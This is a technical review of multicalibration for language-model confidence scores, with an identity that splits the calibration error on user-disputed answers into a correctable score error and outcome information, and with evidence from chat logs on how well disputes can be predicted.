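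Models that were well calibrated after training were usually also close to multicalibrated. On tabular data, multicalibration did not significantly improve simple neural networks. There is a theoretical reason to expect this, since training that minimises a suitable loss can also produce multicalibration. Multicalibration improved models that start out poorly calibrated, such as naive Bayes classifiers, by 0.05 or more, but isotonic regression, which fits a single non-decreasing curve from score to accuracy and needs no tuning, often improved them nearly as much.

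Multicalibration helped more on images and text, where the original patching algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments and isotonic regression did so in four. For a small language model that classified online comments as toxic or not, multicalibration reduced the worst group's error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032. For a network that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, multicalibration reduced it from 0.094 to 0.047, compared with 0.078 for isotonic regression, but also lowered accuracy by about two points. Both models classify text that someone else wrote, so neither result directly measures confidence in generated answers.

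Multicalibration also uses data that could otherwise train the model. On a set of US mortgage applications, the worst group's error was lowest when 40% of the training data went to multicalibration. Accuracy was highest at 10%, about two points above its level at 40%. Reusing the training data for multicalibration sometimes worked, but on a credit-default dataset it raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1. Tuning also takes time, because the best settings changed from one dataset and model to the next, and a full search with 100,000 calibration examples took one to two hours even for simple models.

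A developer who starts with a finished language model doesn't face the same trade-off, since every graded answer can go to calibration. The expense is in grading the answers. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first and checking whether the worst group's error is already acceptable. Detommaso and colleagues' results support this advice, since linear scaling performed nearly as well as their best method.

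### Overconfidence in a model's own responses

The finding that calibrated models tend to be multicalibrated is of little help for chatbots, because they are usually poorly calibrated. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On MMLU, instruction tuning raised the ECE by 13 percentage points on average. Using the chat format, which marks each message as the user's or the assistant's, added almost 3 more. Together, the two changes raised the smaller Qwen3 model's ECE from 0.04 to 0.24.

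They then tested whether confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. The model saw a question with an answer placed either in its own earlier turn or in the user's message, and rated how likely the answer was to be correct. The table shows how much higher the average confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

| How the model gave its confidence | Six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
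|---|---|---|
| Probability of replying "True" | 16 points | 8 points |
| A stated percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| A seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 22 points |

The size of the effect varied widely. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, it was 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model and under 2 for the larger Llama 3.1 model. It also appeared, usually more weakly, on maths problems and questions without answer options. The models became more confident in right and wrong answers alike, so calibration was worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend showing the model its answer as if the user had written it when asking for a confidence score. This reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. Confidence in the four options of a question should total 100%, but even with the answers in the user's message the total was between 135% and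 243%, depending on how the model gave its confidence.

The researchers placed each of the four options, including the three wrong ones, in the model's turn, so the "own" answers were not ones the model had chosen. The experiment therefore measures the effect of where an answer appears in the conversation, and that effect could be different for answers the model produced itself. No user disputed an answer, so the experiment doesn't show how a dispute affects confidence.

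Where the answer appears in the conversation still matters for recalibration, because a correction applies only to scores obtained in one particular way. If a developer fits corrections to scores for answers in the model's own turn, those corrections don't fit scores for answers in the user's message. In a dispute, the model's answer is normally in its own turn and the rival answer is in the user's. If the effect of placement carries over to disputes, directly comparing the two confidence scores would favour the model's answer even when both answers are equally likely to be right.

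### Code and reasoning traces

Later work has extended the method to new kinds of groups. In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) tested four multicalibration approaches on models that write programs, and they describe their study as the first of its kind for code. They defined groups by problem complexity, prompt length, code length and programming language. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* recalibrates scores within groups of question-and-answer pairs and proves guarantees that hold for any data distribution.

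*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) adds groups based on the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Another language model reads this text and answers questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or considers several plausible answers. Each question defines a group. The reasoning doesn't have to reflect how the model arrived at its answer, as long as its features are statistically related to errors in the score.

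Grouping answers by topic can hide errors that appear when they are grouped by the model's reasoning. Among Qwen3-8B's answers on computer security with 70–80% confidence, a score multicalibrated on topics looked accurate, with an average confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 75%. But only 50% of the answers were right when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 91% of the rest. The percentages imply that these sets were small, with about 34 and 53 answers respectively.

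The results on four question sets are more solid. The table shows Brier scores on test questions.

| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| None (histogram binning) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

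The topic groups alone cut the Brier score by 0.010 to 0.034 compared with histogram binning, several times the gains that Detommaso and colleagues found. The model, the starting scores and most of the questions were different, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the larger gains. Adding the reasoning groups cut the score by a further 4.5% to 15%.

Grouping answers by their reasoning also improved calibration within topics, even though the corrections never used the topics. This seems to be because the topics share a pattern. In all six MMLU topics that Fedorova and colleagues display, histogram binning left answers with hesitant reasoning overconfident and the others underconfident when initial confidence was 90–100%. Such a pattern may also carry over to new kinds of questions better than a topic does. When the researchers applied corrections from one question set to another,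 those based on reasoning transferred well, although each correction still worked best on its own set.

Adding groups can also make a score worse. Fedorova and colleagues construct an example with three equally common types of question. The model is always right on type A, never right on type B and right 60% of the time on type C, but its confidence scores are 20%, 80% and 20%. If the only group consists of A and B, the procedure moves A to 100% and B to 0%, and the Brier score falls from 0.56 to 0.13. The procedure always makes the patch with the largest immediate gain, so if the developer adds a group that contains everything, it first raises A and C together to 80%, the score that B already has. The remaining errors largely cancel within each group, so the procedure stops, and the Brier score ends at 0.32. A stricter tolerance would not fix this, because no group separates A from B once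 they share a score.

These methods need a clear right-or-wrong label for every answer. A page-long reply with ten claims has no single label Y, and a user may dispute only one of the claims. A developer would have to label each claim separately or settle for one label for the whole reply.

They also need graded answers that resemble the ones users will receive. Detommaso and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for prompts distributed like those in the calibration data, not for prompts designed to cause errors.

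### Where the groups come from

The groups in these language-model studies are based on the question, the answer, the starting score or the model's reasoning, all of which are part of X. Detommaso and colleagues would also allow information about the user if it is available when the model answers.

None of the groups consists of answers that users disputed, because the question sets have answer keys but no users. Hansen and colleagues deliberately avoided groups defined by a model's own mistakes, because calibration on those could require a perfect predictor. Detommaso and colleagues used 23 categories, two of which, "Common Misconceptions" and "Controversial and Sensitive Topics", seem likely to attract more objections than geometry does. But the categories served only as subject labels, and the experiments had no real objections to compare them with.

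## Splitting the error on disputed answers into two parts

Multicalibration can correct part of the error on disputed answers even though X does not include the dispute. This is possible because users may object more to some kinds of answer than to others, and a program can often identify the kind from X. An identity separates the error that multicalibration can correct from the error that no confidence score can correct.

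### The identity

Let p(X) = P(Y = 1 | X) be the probability that an answer is correct given everything known before the user replies, and let π(X) = P(C = 1 | X) be the probability that the user disputes it. The derivation starts from the product C(Y − f(X)), which equals the residual Y − f(X) for a disputed answer and zero otherwise.

1. Take one X at a time. The score f(X) is then a fixed number, so the average of the product is 𝔼[CY | X] − π(X)f(X).
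2. By definition, the covariance of C and Y given X is 𝔼[CY | X] − π(X)p(X). The average in step 1 therefore equals π(X)(p(X) − f(X)) + Cov(C, Y | X).
3. Average this over all cases with confidence v:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(Y-f) \mid f=v] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\pi(X)(p(X)-f(X)) \mid f=v]}_{\text{score error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(C,Y \mid X) \mid f=v]}_{\text{outcome information}}$$

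4. The left side is the share of answers at level v that users dispute, multiplied by the average residual of those answers. Dividing by that share gives the calibration gap on disputed answers:

$$P(Y=1 \mid f=v,\,C=1) - v = \frac{\text{score error} + \text{outcome information}}{P(C=1 \mid f=v)}$$

The score error is the model's own mistake, weighted towards the answers that users tend to dispute. The outcome information is what we learn about correctness from the dispute, beyond what we know from X. *Omnipredictors* (2021) gives a rule for quantifying this: the covariance of any quantity with a yes-or-no variable is the probability of "yes" times the amount by which a "yes" shifts the quantity's average. Here, Cov(C, Y | X) is π(X) times the change in the probability of correctness when the user objects.

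Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, prove a related formula for advertising. A model at Microsoft Ads scores how relevant each ad is to a search, and filters remove some ads before an auction. At each confidence level, the average residual of the surviving ads equals the average residual before filtering, plus the covariance of residual and survival divided by the share that survives. The formula uses only the score, not the rest of X, so for a calibrated score its covariance is the sum of the two parts above. In the two regions tested, the ECE rose from under 2 points to about 8 after filtering, with no change to the model.

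### Score error

Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to its answers on two equally common types of question. It is right on 90% of type A and 70% of type B. Users dispute 5% of type A answers and 15% of type B answers, whether or not the answers are right.

| | Answers | Right | Disputed | Disputed and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1,000 | 900 | 50 | 45 |
| Type B | 1,000 | 700 | 150 | 105 |
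| Both | 2,000 | 1,600 | 200 | 150 |

The model is calibrated overall, but only 75% of the disputed answers are right. Within each type, disputed answers are right as often as undisputed ones, so the covariance is zero and the whole gap is score error. The identity gives the same gap: ½ × 0.05 × 0.1 − ½ × 0.15 × 0.1 = −0.005, and dividing by the disputed share of 0.10 gives −5 points.

Multicalibration over the two types removes the gap. It moves the model's confidence to 90% on type A and 70% on type B, which match the shares of disputed answers that are right (45 of 50 and 105 of 150). The developer needs graded answers and their question types, but no record of disputes.

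This works because the score error equals the average of π(X)(Y − f(X)) at level v, which multicalibration keeps small when the weight function g is π. Here π is 0.05 times the indicator of type A plus 0.15 times that of type B, so scores calibrated on both types are also calibrated under the weight π. In general, the score error is zero if the collection contains π or groups whose weighted sum is π.

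Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, prove a similar result about doctors who sometimes ignore a risk score. One doctor might ignore it for patients with high blood pressure and another for patients aged 65 or over. A single set of predictions can be nearly optimal for both doctors on the patients for whom they follow it, provided that the multicalibration covers the rules they use to decide when to follow it. The guarantee weakens in proportion as a doctor follows the predictions for a smaller share of patients, for the same reason that the identity divides by the share disputed. If doctors may decide in arbitrary ways, only p(X) itself is good enough for all of them, and nobody can learn p(X) from limited data.

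Programs that select answers can cause the same problem. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a verifier model scored candidate responses and passed on the one with the highest score. After conventional calibration on individual responses, confidence in the selected responses was too high in 111 of 113 generator–verifier pairs when there were 16 candidates. With 32 candidates, 78% of the selected responses with 80–90% confidence were correct. The other candidates' scores contain information about the problem's difficulty that the winning score may lack. The program has all the scores, so a developer can use them to correct the confidence.

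### Outcome information

Users often have information that the model does not. In the earlier example of the application deadline, the user who objected had the official notice. Another user might ask the same question and get the same answer without having the notice. X is the same for both, but only the first has a good reason to object.

The covariance between disputes and correctness can account for the whole gap in the earlier example of 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, where only 40 of the 100 disputed answers were right. Suppose nothing in X distinguishes one answer from another. The share of answers that are both disputed and right is 0.04. If disputes were unrelated to correctness, it would be 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. The covariance is therefore −0.04, and dividing it by the disputed share of 0.10 gives the gap of −40 points.

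The covariance can also be written in terms of how often users dispute right and wrong answers. If these rates are a and b for a given X, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(C,Y \mid X) = p(X)\,(1-p(X))\,(a-b).$$

In the example, the outcome information is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.05 − 0.30) = −0.04. It is zero if, among answers that look alike, users dispute right and wrong ones at the same rate. It is negative if they dispute the wrong ones more often, and positive if a popular misconception leads them to dispute the right ones more often.

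Users can supply information about the outcome even if they are less accurate than the model. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for this. The test pairs cases with nearly identical X, swaps the two human judgments at random in each pair, and checks whether the humans' error goes up. If the judgments contain no information about the outcome beyond X, swapping them should make little difference. The paper applies the test to emergency-room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge these patients, but the decisions still appeared to contain information that the score lacked. The same test could be run on chatbot conversations by swapping dispute labels between similar answers.

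A positive result does not show where the information comes from. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) uses this approach to study college advisors, who may know about a student's family emergency that the college's risk predictions miss. It recommends looking for corroborating evidence that advisors use such knowledge, for example in records of how they make decisions.

### Where the boundary between the two parts falls

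Some of what looks like private knowledge may already be in X, in a form the model fails to use. Alur, Raghavan and Shah compared radiologists with eight algorithms on 500 chest X-rays. For 148 patients, all eight algorithms diagnosed a partly or fully collapsed lung. Among these patients, one radiologist disagreed with the algorithms on 16% of those who had the condition and 43% of those who did not. The study took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct diagnosis, which may favour a human reader. The radiologist saw only the X-ray, so the extra information was in the image.

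For factual questions, p(X) may be exactly 0 or 1. The covariance in the formula above is then zero, so the entire gap on disputed answers is score error. In principle, a perfect reader of X could remove this error, but that reader would have to know every answer. Dwork and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from outcomes alone whether the true probabilities are all 0 or 1.

The identity is more useful if X is replaced by a summary that a real scoring program can use, such as the topic, the length of the answer and the model's own score. The derivation works for any summary that determines f(X). The total gap stays the same, but its split between the two parts depends on the summary. In the example with two types of question, a developer who knows only the score would find a covariance of −0.005 and no score error. If the developer can distinguish the types, the same −0.005 becomes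 score error, which multicalibration can remove. The covariance that remains after the developer has used the best available features is, for practical purposes, information that only the user can supply.

### Why no confidence score removes the outcome information

The score f does not appear in Cov(C, Y | X), so changing the scores regroups answers by confidence level but does not change how users' objections relate to correctness for a given X. Even a score equal to p(X) does not change this part. In the example of 1,000 answers, p(X) is 80% for every answer, but the disputed ones are right only 40% of the time.

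If a developer lowered every score to 40%, the scores would be calibrated on the disputed answers but 40 points too low overall, because 80% of all the answers are right. McMahan and Muralidharan (2012), in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*, observe that a single prediction function generally can't be calibrated on several distributions at once.

Somani and colleagues avoided this conflict by recalibrating the scores only on the ads that survived the filters, which reduced the pre-auction ECE by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. This was possible because the filters act before the auction uses the scores. By contrast, a chatbot that states its confidence along with its answer has to choose a number before the user objects.

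When there is outcome information, a score can be calibrated on disputed answers only if an opposite score error cancels it at every confidence level. In the next example, the model again gives 80% confidence to both types of question. Users now object more often to type A and, within each type, more often to wrong answers than to right ones.

| | Right answers | Of these, disputed | Wrong answers | Of these, disputed | Share of disputed answers that are right |
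|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 900 | 90 | 100 | 14 | 87% |
| Type B | 700 | 14 | 300 | 12 | 54% |
| Both | 1,600 | 104 | 400 | 26 | 80% |

The flat 80% score is calibrated on all answers. It is also calibrated on the disputed ones, because two effects cancel: the disputed answers are mostly of the easier type, which raises their accuracy by 6 points, and users' ability to spot errors lowers it by 6 points. If the developer multicalibrates over the types, the scores become 90% and 70%, but disputed answers with those scores are right 87% and 54% of the time. The calibration error on disputed answers therefore rises from zero to 6 points. Their average squared error still falls from 0.160 to 0.149, because the new scores are more informative.

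Good calibration on disputed answers can therefore be a coincidence that disappears when the model improves. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studies an extended form of multicalibration whose groups can depend on the outcome as well as on X. The flat 80% score meets this condition for the disputed answers, but p(X) does not. For groups that depend only on X, p(X) is always multicalibrated, but when groups can also depend on the outcome, there may be no useful score that qualifies.

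### Three extreme users

If a user disputes every answer, the disputed answers are all the answers. C is always 1, so its covariance with Y is zero, and the gap on disputed answers is the ordinary calibration gap. A model that is calibrated overall is therefore also calibrated on the disputed answers.

The same holds for a user who disputes answers at random, say one in ten. The disputed answers are then a random sample, so the score error is a tenth of the overall error, and dividing it by the disputed share of one tenth gives the overall error again.

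At the other extreme, a user knows every answer and disputes only the wrong ones. None of the disputed answers are right, so at 80% confidence the gap is −80 points. The identity gives the same gap, since the covariance is −0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16 and the disputed share is 0.20. A score calibrated on these disputes would have to be 0 for every wrong answer and, if it were also calibrated overall, 1 for every right answer. Wu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a group defined by the outcome, and point out that such a score is impossible when the outcomes contain any noise.

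Real users fall somewhere between these extremes. A user who objects to answers about vaccines contributes only score error if the topic is visible in X and the user objects to right and wrong answers equally often, while a user who looks up each doubtful claim contributes outcome information.

### Dawid's condition

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid works out which subsets of forecasts a forecaster can expect to be calibrated on. He considers someone who states the probability of rain for the next day, every day over a long period. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that all the forecasts come from a single probability distribution, updated on everything learned so far, including whether it rained on earlier days. An inspector picks a test set of days and compares the share of rainy days in it with the average forecast for those days.

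Let ξᵢ be 1 if day i is in the test set and 0 otherwise. Dawid calls the selection *admissible* if ξᵢ is determined by what the forecaster knows on day i − 1. The inspector can otherwise use any rule, and can decide day by day. Dawid proved that if the selection is admissible and the test set grows without limit, the difference between the share of rainy days and the average forecast in the test set tends to zero with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution.

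The proof depends on one step. If Yᵢ is 1 when it rains on day i and fᵢ is the forecast made the day before, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\xi_i\,(Y_i - f_i) \mid \text{day } i-1] = \xi_i\,\mathbb{E}[Y_i - f_i \mid \text{day } i-1] = 0.$$

The selection is already fixed when the forecaster states the probability, so it can move outside the average, and the errors on the selected days average out in the long run. X doesn't determine C, so C can't be moved outside the average, which leaves the covariance in the identity.

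Dawid notes that the theorem fails if the selection can depend on the outcome. An inspector who picks only dry days gets a test set with no rain, whatever the forecasts were. Similarly, the user who knows every answer disputes only wrong ones. For a chatbot, "answers to questions about dates" is an admissible selection. So is "answers given right after the user disputed the previous one", because the earlier dispute is part of the conversation history. "Answers that the user is about to dispute" is admissible only if X determines the dispute.

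Calibration does not require disputes to be known in advance. Disputes decided by a coin toss are unpredictable, but they do not harm calibration because the toss is unrelated to correctness. It is enough that C and Y are unrelated given X, which is one of the conditions under which Somani and colleagues prove that selection preserves calibration.

Under Dawid's theorem, coherent forecasters should expect to be calibrated, but they may not be. Oakes (1985) showed that for any forecasting rule, some possible sequence of outcomes would leave it miscalibrated, for instance one where it rains on 20% of the days with an 80% forecast. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) strengthens an earlier result of this kind by proving that most sequences of outcomes, in a topological sense, leave a forecaster miscalibrated, even though a Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated. Dawid saw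 a problem in his theorem because it requires a coherent forecaster to rule out miscalibration that any sensible person would consider possible.

Language models don't meet the assumptions of Dawid's theorem. In experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the confidence that models stated in the four options of a question added up to well over 100%, so it can't have come from a single coherent distribution. Multicalibration relies on graded answers instead of the forecaster's beliefs. Its guarantee holds, within a tolerance, on a chosen collection of groups, whereas Dawid's covers every admissible selection.

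## Can a dispute be predicted from the question and the answer?

Multicalibration removes the score error on disputed answers only if a program can tell from the question and answer which answers users tend to dispute. The error that remains depends on whether users object more to wrong answers than to right ones that look the same. Users whose disputes are hard to predict may still object more to the wrong answers, and users whose disputes are easy to predict may not.

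Most of the evidence on both points comes from logs of real conversations, especially WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs.

### How often users dispute answers

Biswas and Lin first had their classifier decide whether a user's reply engaged with a checkable claim or recommendation. About three quarters of the 489,283 replies did, and in 28.7% of those the user either checked the answer or challenged it. In the rest, which they label "accepting", the user carried on without visible doubt, though some of these users may have checked the answer elsewhere. Biswas and Lin report checks and challenges as one total, but their figures on how often one kind of reply follows another imply that challenges alone make up roughly 14% of all replies.

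Two other counts are close to that. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat as negative feedback (17%), positive feedback (1%) or neither (82%). Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% came right after such an answer. The agreement is partly luck, because the studies count different things. For example, one dissatisfied user in the ChatGPT dataset asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and replied "SHORTER", without disputing anything in the answer.

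A broader definition gives a much higher rate. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations in full and marked every user message that rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake, asked for missing information or praised the answer. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of the messages counted as feedback, and little of it was praise. Two annotators agreed well on what was feedback (Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

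Automatic labels add their own error. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. A detector this accurate would underestimate the feedback rate by about 40%. Newer models probably do better, but Biswas and Lin's classifier may also miss challenges, which would make their rates too low.

Users who disagree and leave don't appear in any of these counts. In the conversations that Huang studied, users left somewhat more often after the assistant contradicted them than after it endorsed their position. Among users who replied after a contradiction, 20.5% pushed back. The rate was 14.0% in a random subsample that counted departures as no pushback. Logs may therefore undercount disagreement most after contradictions, when it is most common.

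### Features of the question and the answer

Biswas and Lin tested how well simple facts about an exchange predict whether the user will accept, check or challenge the answer. They fitted a statistical model to four fifths of the conversations and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every fifth had served as the test. No conversation was in both the training and test data at once. The table shows the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

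| Information available to the predictor | AUC on new conversations |
|---|---|
| Features of the answer | 0.551 |
| Topic, intent and position in the conversation | 0.592 |
| Topic, intent, position and answer features | 0.603 |
| Topic, intent, position and which model answered | 0.605 |
| All of these | 0.615 |
| All of these, plus length and truncation | 0.621 |

The predictions are weak. With all features included, the predictor ranks a random pair of cases correctly only 62% of the time, and with the answer's features alone it does barely better than chance.

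Biswas and Lin's figure of 0.621 is the average of three AUCs, one for predicting each type of reply (challenge, check or acceptance) against the other two. A developer would want to know how well challenges alone can be predicted, which could be better or worse than the average. The analysis also covers only replies that engaged with a claim, and a system can't know in advance which replies will.

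The AUC of 0.621 is not an upper limit, because the predictors were coarse. The answer features were eleven yes-or-no facts, such as whether the answer contained a link, a hedge or a refusal. A program detected most of them by matching word patterns, and in small audits between 67% and 85% of the answers it flagged had the feature. The topic was one of seven categories, taken from the user's opening message, so a conversation that moved from recipes to tax law kept its original category. The predictor had no access to the text itself, the model's confidence or the user's earlier replies. More data of the same kind would hardly help, since the AUC was only 0.625 on the data used for fitting, but better features might. Errors in the labels also lower the AUC, and a human reviewer agreed with only 81% of the "accepting" labels.

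The answer's features add little to the prediction because the informative ones are rare. The ratio of challenges to acceptances is about twice as high when an answer contains a refusal, and nearly three times as high among people looking for information. But refusals occur in only 2,159 of the 368,644 exchanges, or 0.6%. Phrases that invoke research, experts or reports occur in 32% of answers, but the ratio is only 7% higher when they are present.

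Some associations also change direction between settings. Hedged answers drew relatively more challenges from people looking for information and fewer from people asking for technical help. Answers with visible reasoning text drew more challenges in ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users shared publicly, and fewer in WildChat. A developer who used one product's logs to learn which answers attract disputes could therefore get the direction of an association wrong for another product.

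Even the finding on refusals is uncertain. Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 turns each from answers that drew negative feedback, answers that drew positive feedback and answers chosen at random, and found refusals about equally common in all three. In WildChat, fewer than 1% of answers were refusals, so each group had under ten and the study could easily have missed a doubling. In their other dataset, LMSYS, where people mostly come to compare models, the rate was about 2.5%, so a doubling should have been detectable. Their result may differ from the finding on refusals because they defined feedback more broadly, or because of what people want when they are testing a model.

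A more promising feature is whether the answer contradicts the user. In Huang's data, 20.5% of users who replied to a contradiction pushed back, against 8.2% of those who replied to an endorsement. A program can detect a contradiction before the user replies, and none of Biswas and Lin's features captures it. But the feature applies only when the user has stated a position, and Huang selected unusually clear contradictions. In a random sample of 50, the rate of pushback was 8–10%, with an interval from about 2% to 22%.

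### Reading the whole answer

A language model that reads the text can use more information than a list of features provides. Saito and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect dissatisfaction from the assistant's answer alone or from the user's next message alone. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over different thresholds. Random guessing would score 17.8%, the base rate of dissatisfaction. The better classifier scored 32.0% with the answer and 33.1% with the user's next message, so the answer predicted dissatisfaction about as well as the user's reply did.

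This might mean that dissatisfaction is fairly predictable, or that people's next messages contain little sign of it. GPT-5.1, which received no training on the task, did hardly better than chance when given the answer (20.3%) and somewhat better when given the user's message (25.9%). The dataset is also tiny, and the trained classifier's score with the answer varied by about 7 points between random splits. Messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and test sets. Since dissatisfaction may cluster by conversation, some of the classifier's apparent ability to predict it could come from recognising the conversation.

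Peng and colleagues extracted 186,000 cases of clear positive or negative feedback from WildChat and trained a model to predict the user's reaction from the conversation history, the question and the answer. On 948 held-out cases, it ranked well-received answers above badly received ones more reliably than standard reward models, which learn from annotators' comparisons of pairs of answers. With the amount of data held constant, training on data from ten times as many users improved results on a standard test of reward models.

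That is good evidence that the text contains a signal, but the test was easier than predicting disputes. Peng and colleagues removed the neutral replies, which make up most real traffic, and asked only whether a strong reaction would be good or bad. A chatbot has to pick out the answers users will dispute from all the others, including those that will get no reaction.

### What the conversation so far reveals

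The user's previous replies are part of X, and they are informative. Biswas and Lin counted how often each pair of reply types occurred in consecutive turns.

| The user's previous reply | Share of next replies that challenge the answer |
|---|---|
| Challenged the answer | 34.6% |
| Asked for evidence or confirmation | 17.4% |
| Accepted the answer | 10.1% |
| Did not engage with a checkable claim | 9.4% |

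A user who has just challenged an answer is more than three times as likely to challenge the next one as a user who accepted the last answer. By a rough calculation, ranking answers only by the user's previous reply would predict challenges with an AUC of about 0.64, if the four kinds of reply occur in the long-run proportions that these rates imply. The task behind the 0.621 is not identical, but the previous reply alone seems to predict about as well as all of the other features together. A developer could combine the previous reply with those features.

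Most of the repetition reflects differences between conversations, not one challenge prompting the next. Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies inside each conversation and found that about three quarters of the excess repetition remained. In the most contentious tenth of conversations with at least five replies that engaged with a claim, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers, against 28.7% overall. Differences between conversations account for about 21% of the variation in whether users check or challenge, and adjusting for topic, intent, model and length lowers this only to about 18%. So most of what makes a conversation contentious can't be detected from those features and shows only once the user starts replying.

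The cause is unknown. Some people may be more sceptical than others, some tasks may invite correction, or the model may have made an error and kept repeating it. Biswas and Lin grouped the data by conversation, not by person, so their results don't show whether someone who disputes answers in one conversation will do so in another. A service with user accounts could check this in its own logs.

History is also unavailable for the first answer in a conversation. The median WildChat conversation in the study has two answers with a reply, so history can typically help with only one of them. Even after a user challenges an answer, about two thirds of the next replies don't contain a challenge, so a group of answers that follow a challenge would still be mostly undisputed.

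### Whether users object more to wrong answers

These results concern whether a program can predict disputes. They don't show whether a disputed answer is less likely to be right. To find that out, researchers need the dispute ratio, which is how many times more often users dispute wrong answers than right answers with the same confidence. If the ratio is 1, a dispute carries no information about correctness.

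Huang's rates, mentioned at the start, come closest to this for real users, but they don't hold confidence fixed. The table compares them with the rates for the study's main simulated user, a GPT model that wrote the user's next message in the same conversations.

| Who replies, and to what | Pushback when the assistant is judged correct | Pushback when it is judged incorrect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
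| Real users, after a contradiction | 19.3% | 23.8% | 1.2 |
| Real users, after an endorsement | 7.2% | 12.2% | 1.7 |
| Simulated users, after a contradiction | 21.1% | 48.8% | 2.3 |
| Simulated users, after an endorsement | 16.2% | 58.1% | 3.6 |

Real users push back more because they are contradicted than because they are misinformed. When the assistant is correct, contradicting the user raises pushback by 12 points compared with endorsing the user's view, while taking an incorrect position raises it by only about 5 points. This suggests that what provokes objections is largely visible in X, and that an objection is only weak evidence of an error.

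The 5 points are uncertain. Huang's 95% intervals for real users after a contradiction run from 16.2% to 22.5% for correct positions and from 17.8% to 29.7% for incorrect ones, so chance could easily explain the difference. After an endorsement, the evidence for a real difference is somewhat stronger but still borderline. Huang had not planned the split by correctness. After a contradiction, "incorrect" often means that the assistant was wrong to object or refuse, not that it got a fact wrong.

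A language model also decided which positions were correct. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 150 of the contradictions, the ratio for real users among them was 1.9. The two models agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52), and the new ratio is based on about 11 objections to correct positions and 17 to incorrect ones. Random labelling errors would pull the ratio towards 1. For example, if users dispute 10% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and a judge mislabels a fifth of each kind in a balanced sample, the measured rates are 12% and 18%, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5.

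These rates are also hard to apply to the outcome information, the part of the error that no confidence score can remove, because they pool all kinds of questions. Users may object more on topics where models make more mistakes. In the previous section's example of two question types, users disputed right and wrong answers equally often within each type. Over both types together, they disputed 9.4% of the right answers (150 of 1,600) and 12.5% of the wrong ones (50 of 400), a ratio of 1.3, even though a dispute adds no information once the type is known. Huang's ratio after a contradiction is no larger than that. Separating this effect of topic from a tendency to dispute wrong answers more often would require comparing right and wrong answers with the same X, or at least with the same topic and confidence.

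Users sometimes object to answers for reasons unrelated to errors. Peng and colleagues noticed that users often react badly when a model properly refuses a sensitive request, so they relabelled about 572 such cases in their training data. With the relabelling, the smaller of their two models recognised a justified refusal as the better response 90.4% of the time, compared with only 28.5% without it. These cases made up about 0.3% of the dataset, so even a few unjustified objections can badly mislead a program that treats every objection as a sign of error.

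Comparisons between models weakly support the same conclusion. In WildChat, users checked or challenged 20.1% of the answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 34.8% of those from a late version of GPT-4o, which is generally more accurate. The two versions served different people at different times, and GPT-4o's users may have brought harder tasks, so the gap doesn't show that better models provoke more disputes. But it does make the raw dispute rate a poor substitute for an error rate.

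### Why simulated users mislead

Real disputes over graded answers are scarce, so a developer may want to generate them with simulated users. Huang's comparison is evidence against doing so. The main simulator objected mostly when the assistant was judged wrong, as a fact-checker would, rather than like someone with an opinion. In one conversation, a user argued that, for a distant observer, black holes never swallow anything, because the fall takes infinite time and the hole evaporates in finite time. The assistant agreed. The real user then restated the argument, but the simulated user, playing the same person, attacked it. A language model read 20 conversations in which the simulator disputed the assistant's agreement with the user, and found that the simulator corrected the user's own claim in 10 of them, which no real user did.

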